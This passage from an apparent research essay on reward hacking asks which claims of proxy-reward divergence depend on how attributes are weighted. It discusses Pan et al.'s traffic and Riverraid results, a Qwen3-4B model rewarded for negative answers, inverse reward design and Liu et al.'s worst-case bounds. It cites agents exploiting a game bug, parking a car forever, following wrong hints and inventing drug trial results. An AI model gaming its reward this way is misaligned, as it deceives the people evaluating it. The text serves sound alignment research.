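| Correlation between the attributes | Weights 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 | Weights 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | −0.04 |
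| −0.8 | 0.49 | −0.53 |

When the attributes rise together, even opposite weights give almost the same ranking. Students who do well on one test, for example, tend to do well on others. A similar correlation may be why changing the bankers' weights hardly affected the ranking of general-purpose language models. But when the attributes conflict strongly, people with different weights can rank the options in nearly opposite orders.

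Optimisation tends to produce such conflicts. An untrained policy can often improve on every attribute at once, so its early progress looks good under almost any weights. Once the easy improvements run out, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. An agent trained on a proxy that omits or underweights the second attribute will keep giving it up to get more of the first.

Neth gives an example that we can extend to different weights. The world has two good attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The proxy counts only x, so optimising it eventually gives an x of about 4.25 and a y of 0. If both attributes start at 3, their sum falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the sum rises from 4 to 4.25. With a weight of k on x and 1 − k on y, the final score is 4.25k, so the first case is a loss only if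 k is below 0.71 and the second only if k is below 0.47. A better starting point therefore widens the range of weights that would support a charge of reward hacking.

The nine cases that Pan and colleagues constructed give the reply some support. As the networks grew, the reference score fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, but it fell for three of the four that used different attributes and for the one that measured too small an area. This suggests that researchers should worry more about which attributes they include than about the exact weights.

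But it's weak evidence. If the type of error made no difference, chance would split the four failures among these eight proxies at least this unevenly about half the time. One of the three misweightings that passed, in the game Riverraid, failed when the researchers trained for longer. The categories also overlap, since ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. We could reasonably count that case as an extreme misweighting, which would make the failure counts two out of five for misweightings and two out of three for the other errors.

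These experiments also varied the weights in the proxy, while the reply concerns the weights in the reference. A wrong weight in a proxy matters only if it leads training to a different policy, which a small error might not do, but a wrong weight in a reference can change the verdict on a policy that already exists. So even if three of the four misweighted proxies were harmless, that would not show that the same share of doubtful references is harmless.

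Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and reference scores were usually strongly and positively correlated across 30 runs of the same policy. The correlation was somewhat lower for trained policies than for those from early in training, but it was negative in only one task, where the proxy used average speed instead of commute time. Hacking still occurred in several tasks with a positive correlation. A policy's luckier runs may score higher on both objectives even if training has lowered its average reference score.

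### Which claims depend on the weights

Some claims of divergence hold however the attributes are weighted, because the policy does no better on any attribute and worse on at least one. This is uncommon when the proxy measures something valuable, since training usually improves that attribute, and more common when the proxy rewards something that nobody wants for its own sake.

Some behaviors are worse under any sensible reference objective, such as following a wrong hint in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. In another example, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for negative final answers as well as correct ones. The trained model always gave a negative answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. It solved 4.1% of the problems in four attempts, fewer than the original model did. A negative sign has no value in itself, so this policy is worse than either comparison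 model under any sensible reference.

The parked car is almost as clear a case. Its commute keeps growing, so any positive weight on average commute time will eventually outweigh the gain in speed, unless someone caps the commute score. A researcher who includes only average speed will still miss the problem, so the verdict of divergence depends on which attributes the researcher includes, though not on their exact weights.

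Neth gives a general condition for claims like this. Suppose the proxy omits an attribute that is currently above its lowest level, and every possible world with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy far enough will then make things worse than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, not weights. It also applies more widely than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which excludes any objective with a limit on how bad things can get.

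The condition still involves a judgment about trade-offs, since it assumes that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing the attribute. Most people would accept that assumption if the attribute is whether a passenger ever arrives, but they might not accept it for punctuality or a smooth ride. In the example with two attributes that both start at 3, someone who gives x a weight of 0.8 would willingly let y fall to 0.

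Other claims rest on a broken rule or a fault in the simulator. Pan and colleagues trained agents to survive in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible. Some of the agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they got a high proxy reward without flying anywhere. We can call this an exploit without deciding how many points a peaceful flight is worth, because the game is supposed to move the plane. The paper's summary table still lists this task as having no misalignment, since the game score generally rose with network size. A trend in reference scores can therefore hide an exploit that someone watching the runs would notice.

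The remaining claims depend on weights, and their authors should say which ones.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A model gives the hinted answer when the hint is wrong | Whether the answer is correct |
| A model always gives a negative answer | Whether the answer is correct |
| A car parks on the ramp forever | Whether every passenger's journey counts |
| A plane stays at the start of the level | What the game is supposed to simulate |
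| An agent invents trial results for a drug | Whether it followed the instructions |
| A model guesses instead of solving the problem | The weight on correctness, and whether brevity counts for wrong answers |
| A government imposes an early lockdown | The weight on political cost |
| A patient gets safer but more expensive treatment | The weight on money compared with health |

A claim can move between these groups when the facts change. The verdict on a taxi with one extra hard brake per trip depends on the weights, but the verdict on a taxi that brakes hard enough to injure passengers probably doesn't. Better evidence about the weights can also strengthen a claim. For example, if nearly all patients who had to pay for their own insulin rejected the safer treatment at its actual price, the 2022 diabetes result would be a convincing case of misalignment for those patients.

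### Judging a policy by many references

Researchers who can't settle on one set of weights can report results for all the plausible ones. Suppose passengers' answers put the weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.7. The table compares human driving and the trained taxi with a third policy, which scores 0.75 on speed and 0.62 on comfort.

| Policy | Score if speed has weight 0.4 | Score if speed has weight 0.7 |
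|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Taxi trained for speed | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Third policy | 0.67 | 0.71 |

A weighted sum changes linearly with the weight, so a policy that is better at both ends of the interval is better everywhere between them. The third policy improves on human driving for every plausible weight, but the taxi trained for speed does not. With more attributes, the researcher only has to check the corners of the set of plausible weights.

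The share of weights under which the policy hacked its reward can be misleading, because it depends on how the weights are assumed to be distributed. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, the chance that the taxi trained for speed is worse than human driving is 57%. If instead every ratio of the two weights within the same limits is equally likely, the chance is 40%. A researcher should therefore report the critical weight, and give a percentage only with a justification for the distribution.

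Liu and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they scored policies on 1,000 sets of weights. They put the resulting references on a common scale by requiring each to have the same average and spread under the baseline policy. This keeps references with larger numbers from dominating. But it makes the comparison depend on what varies in the baseline's behaviour, so a different baseline could give a different set of references.

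Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, derives a set of possible objectives from the reward the designer wrote. It starts with a probability for each candidate objective, then raises the probability of those for which the written reward would have produced good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer writes a reward for crossing a map of grass and dirt, and never considers lava. Any value for lava would have led to the same route on that map, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's value, and a cautious agent that later encounters lava will go around it.

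We can read published references in the same way. If researchers wrote the pandemic formula with ordinary policies in mind, its political weight of 10 is some evidence of what they wanted from those policies. It's much weaker evidence that they thought one early restriction was as bad as every inhabitant being critically ill for a day.

The method still needs an initial set of candidate objectives with probabilities, and an attribute missing from all of them stays missing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it also assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour. They say their test environments don't meet this assumption, because optimising the proxy produces very poor policies even in the environment it was written for. Their repair method doesn't need a probability for every possible objective, but it assumes that all the preferences it learns from reflect a single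 true objective.

Liu and colleagues use the set of references during training as well. They look for the policy with the best result under the worst reference that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They measure the proxy in standard deviations under the baseline policy, and prove that the improvement on the true objective, in the same kind of units, is at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

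G is the policy's gain on the proxy. The χ² divergence measures how much the states and actions the policy visits differ from the baseline's. If r is 0.8, G is 1 and χ² is 2, the policy is guaranteed to beat the baseline by at least about 0.2. If χ² is 5 instead, the lower bound falls to about −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the baseline.

The guarantee depends heavily on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true objective. If r were 0.3, the first policy's lower bound would be about −0.65 instead of 0.2. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

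Preparing for the worst reference can also make a policy too cautious, since that reference may be one that no person would hold. The second version of Liu and colleagues' method reduces this problem by taking the list of attributes as known and allowing only references that are weighted sums of them. People can also read the worst-case weights to see which attributes the policy neglects. The method is still weak if the list is incomplete. Neth makes a similar point about agents trained on several proxies at once, since all the proxies can miss the same thing.

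Neither version is much use in situations that the baseline policy never encounters, because a correlation measured on the baseline's behaviour places no limit on how bad the true reward might be elsewhere. Liu and colleagues leave out runs that enter such situations when they calculate scores, and report separately how much time each policy spends in them. This sensibly keeps the averages finite, but if the baseline is human driving, a car that parks on a ramp forever is in this kind of situation, so someone still has to watch what it does there and decide whether it is acceptable.
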